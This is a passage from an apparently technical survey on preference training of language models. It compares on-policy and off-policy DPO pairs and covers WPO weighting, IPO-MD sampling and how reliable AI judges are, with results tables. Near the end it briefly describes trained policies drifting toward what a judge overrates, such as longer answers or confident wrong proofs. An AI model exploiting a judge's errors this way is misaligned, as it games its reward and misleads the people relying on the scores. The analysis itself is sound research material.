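| DPO, every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO, every 5 updates | | | | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| DPO, every update | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
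| GRPO, every update | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

(The paper's main chat table prints these AlpacaEval scores under an Arena-Hard heading, as its later results show.)

Training on stale responses from the model itself gave about half of the possible gain on Math500 and about a quarter on AlpacaEval. In mathematics, refreshing the responses every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing them at every update. The differences between the refreshed runs on AMC23 are well within the margin of error.

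The chat results are less clear. Refreshing every 100 updates made training too unstable, and 32 updates were enough to go through all 1,000 prompts. On Arena-Hard, refreshing every 10 updates scored seven points below refreshing after every update when GPT-4o was the judge, but the two were level when an older GPT-4 was the judge. A developer can probably let the responses get a little old, but how old depends on the task and the training settings. Refreshing less often also saves time, since many machines can write the responses for a whole interval in parallel.

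Fresh responses seem to have reduced likelihood displacement too. In the mathematics runs, the chosen responses' log-probability did not fall much, and adding a supervised fine-tuning term did not help. But in the earlier refusal experiment, pairs sampled once from the starting model led to severe displacement. Refreshing the responses may explain the difference, but the type of pair may also explain it, because a right and a wrong solution are probably less alike than two refusals.

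Online training had its own problems. In mathematics, response lengths could collapse when the reference model stayed fixed, so the researchers updated the reference model too. The model also became much less varied in its choice of next token, which makes the responses in later pairs more alike. Rewarding variety did not reliably prevent this.

### When are other models' responses better?

A weak model has little to learn from a preference between two of its own poor answers. In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) compared off-policy and on-policy pairs over two rounds of DPO. The off-policy pairs used UltraFeedback's responses. For the on-policy pairs, the model wrote new responses to the same prompts at the start of each round. PairRM, a small ranking model, labelled both kinds of pairs.

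The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The second column shows how often PairRM preferred the starting model's responses to UltraFeedback's.

| Model | Own response preferred | Start | One round, old | One round, own | Old, then own | Own, then own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 62% | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 | 40.6 | 44.5 |
| Zephyr-7B | 40% | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 | 33.3 | 19.2 |
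| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% | 5.4 | 7.2 | 4.9 | 7.7 | 5.8 |
| Phi-2 | 23% | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 22% | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |

Llama did best with its own responses in both rounds. Zephyr did better with UltraFeedback in the first round and with its own responses in the second. After the first round, PairRM ranked Zephyr's own responses higher 66% of the time, and training on them added 12.5 points, compared with 3.0 for a second round on UltraFeedback. The three weaker models did better with UltraFeedback at every step, but by at most 2.4 points and sometimes by less than one.

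Sun and colleagues divide training into a *preference injection* stage, when the model hasn't yet learned what good answers look like and benefits from varied responses, and a *preference fine-tuning* stage, when it benefits from good ones. To find out which stage a model is in, they take two of its responses and two from the dataset for each prompt, and have the judge compare each of the model's responses with each of the dataset's. If the dataset's responses win more often, the developer should train on them. This is nearly the same test as counting how often a model beats an old dataset, so the boundary between the stages is roughly where the model's responses start to beat the dataset's.

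Quality alone doesn't explain the stages, though. Sun and colleagues also trained Zephyr on responses by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied. In the first round, this added 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 for UltraFeedback. In the second, it added 8.6, more than another round of UltraFeedback but less than the 12.5 from Zephyr's own responses. Llama was still slightly ahead of Zephyr on AlpacaEval at that point, so Zephyr apparently benefited from training on its own responses for reasons beyond their quality.

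The test is also sometimes wrong. After a round of training on its own responses, Zephyr beat UltraFeedback's responses in 58% of comparisons, but it then gained more from training on UltraFeedback (8.5 points) than from another round on its own responses (5.5 points). With a different loss, SLiC-HF, Llama's win rate fell from 28.9% to 12.7% when the training data was switched from UltraFeedback to its own responses, in line with the test result.

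### Making use of old pairs

Developers don't have to discard old pairs. Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, keep them but give more weight to those that the current model could plausibly have written:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{WPO}} = -\,w(y_c)\,w(y_r)\,\log\sigma(\hat r_c - \hat r_r)$$

$$w(y) = \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})^2}\right)$$

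Here |y| is the number of tokens in the response and v runs over the vocabulary. The denominator is the average probability of a token that the model samples at that position, so a typical response from the model gets a weight near 1. If that average is 0.6 at every position and the model gives each token of an old response a probability of 0.3, the old response's weight is 0.5. A pair of such responses counts a quarter as much as a pair the model has just sampled. The weight averages over tokens because the probability of a whole response is far too small to use. Training treats the weights as constants, so the model can't lower its loss by changing them.

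On UltraFeedback, this raised the length-controlled win rate, averaged over five runs, from 28.2% with DPO to 33.8% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and from 20.6% to 24.4% for a Mistral 7B model. Weighting only by the rejected response worked about as well as using both, while weighting only by the chosen response was usually worse than plain DPO. So it matters more that the model was likely to write the rejected response than the chosen one, which fits the squeezing effect.

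But WPO weights pairs by the probability of their responses, regardless of quality. If a response scoring 8 is as probable under the model as its usual responses, which score 9, a pair that prefers it to a response scoring 6 keeps its full weight. WPO reduces the harm from unfamiliar responses, but it doesn't account for whether the preferred response is good enough to learn from.

Zhou and colleagues got their best results by combining five responses from the model with one from GPT-4-turbo for each prompt. GPT-4-turbo then scored all six. The chosen response needed one of the top scores, and the rejected one had to score at least a point lower. Training on these pairs brought Llama's AlpacaEval score to 44.2% with DPO and 45.8% with WPO. Some prompts gave no suitable pair, and using UltraFeedback pairs for those raised the WPO score to 48.6%. AlpacaEval compares every answer with one by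 GPT-4-turbo, so learning GPT-4-turbo's preferences may have raised the score by more than the answers improved.

Calandriello and colleagues propose another compromise, IPO-MD, which samples responses from a blend of the current and reference models:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y) \propto \pi_\theta(y)^{1-\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta}$$

In this formula, β is a mixing weight, unrelated to the β in DPO. When β is 0, the model generates the responses, and when β is 1, the reference model does. Intermediate values keep the responses close to familiar text while letting them improve as the model improves.

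Collecting pairs in rounds is simpler still, and it makes human judging practical because judges can receive a whole batch at once. Kim et al. and Sun et al. both improved models further with a second round of newly sampled responses.

### Who can rank the new responses?

Training on the model's own responses shifts the difficulty from finding good answers to judging them. In the toy model, two samples have equal quality 82% of the time, and this rises to 98% if the model improves until it writes the 9 with probability 0.99. A program that checks mathematics answers can skip prompts where the responses are equally good, and in Lanchantin and colleagues' runs on mixed tasks it skipped about half of the mathematics prompts in each batch. But a reward model for chat nearly always scores one response higher than the other, even when the difference between them has nothing to do with quality.

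Suppose a judge scores each response at its true quality plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The last column of the table shows the quality gained from correct labels minus the quality lost from wrong ones.

| Pair | Judge is right | Average gain in quality from rejected to chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 8 and 6 | 92% | 1.69 |
| 9.5 and 8.5 | 76% | 0.52 |
| 9.1 and 8.9 | 56% | 0.02 |

A developer would have to average 100 independent judgements of each response to rank the last pair as reliably as the first. Averaging would not remove a slight bias towards long answers, which can decide most comparisons between responses of nearly equal quality.

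The weak pairs used in delta learning have a practical advantage here, because almost any judge can rank a response that scores 8 against one that scores 6. A strong model's own responses might score 9.1 and 8.9, which makes them harder to rank, but if a judge can tell which is better, the pair contains a difference that still matters for the model's performance.

Training can make a judge's errors worse, because the policy will drift towards whatever the judge overrates. Responses grew longer in Lanchantin and colleagues' online chat runs. Guo and colleagues' online model also wrote much longer answers than competing models, though raters still preferred its answers when length was equal. Online DPO on chat prompts alone lowered Llama's Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0, even though Llama had written every response itself. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama on chat and mathematics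 together, with a program checking the mathematics, the score rose to 57.3 and the AlpacaEval gain remained.

Training on the model's own responses solves only part of the problem if the judge stays fixed, because judges can also go out of date. Tang and colleagues' preference model became less accurate as the online policy moved away from the responses they had trained it on. When Guo and colleagues used a fixed reward model in online DPO, the resulting policy won less than 30% of comparisons with a policy trained on PaLM 2-L's direct judgements.

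The policy's implicit reward could not replace the judge either, because in Tang and colleagues' experiments it ranked pairs of the policy's own samples no better than chance.

Whether the judge scores responses or compares them may also matter, but the evidence conflicts. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *Direct Advantage Regression* that an AI judge's scores agreed with people more often than its choices between two responses did. Landesberg found that direct comparison worked much better than scoring each answer separately. Developers would have to test both methods on responses from the model they are training, since a judge that does well on an older model's responses may not do well on these.

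### Weak judges and strong students

If the best available judge is weaker than the model, training becomes a case of *weak-to-strong generalization*, in which a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor's labels. Guo and colleagues point out that when Burns and colleagues studied this problem in 2023, the supervisor and the student had equally difficult tasks. In online DPO, the supervisor only has to choose between two answers, while the student has to write them, so a judge may be useful even if it could not have written either.

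Guo and colleagues tested this with three sizes of PaLM 2 (XS, S and L). The table shows how often the online model won, with Gemini Pro as the evaluator.

| Student | Judge | Task | Against fine-tuned baseline | Against offline DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XS | XS | Summaries | 82% | 36% |
| XS | S | Summaries | 87% | 47% |
| XS | L | Summaries | 95% | 82% |
| S | XS | Helpfulness | 77% | 59% |
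| S | L | Helpfulness | 92% | 89% |

With the smaller XS model as judge, the larger S model improved enough to beat offline DPO, but it improved much more with a stronger judge. On summaries, training on fresh responses labelled by a judge of the student's own size lost to training on old responses with human labels, although human raters scored the two almost equally, at 3.41 and 3.46 out of 5. Much of online DPO's large advantage in the main experiment therefore depended on the quality of the judge.

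A weak judge's random errors partly cancel across many pairs, but its consistent errors don't. If the judge always prefers a confident wrong proof to a hesitant correct one, the student will learn to write confident wrong proofs, and a strong student may become very good at writing them.

Guo and colleagues used a weak judge that was only one size smaller than its student, and both models were small for the time. They note that better responses are harder to tell apart and leave open how well their method works for larger models.
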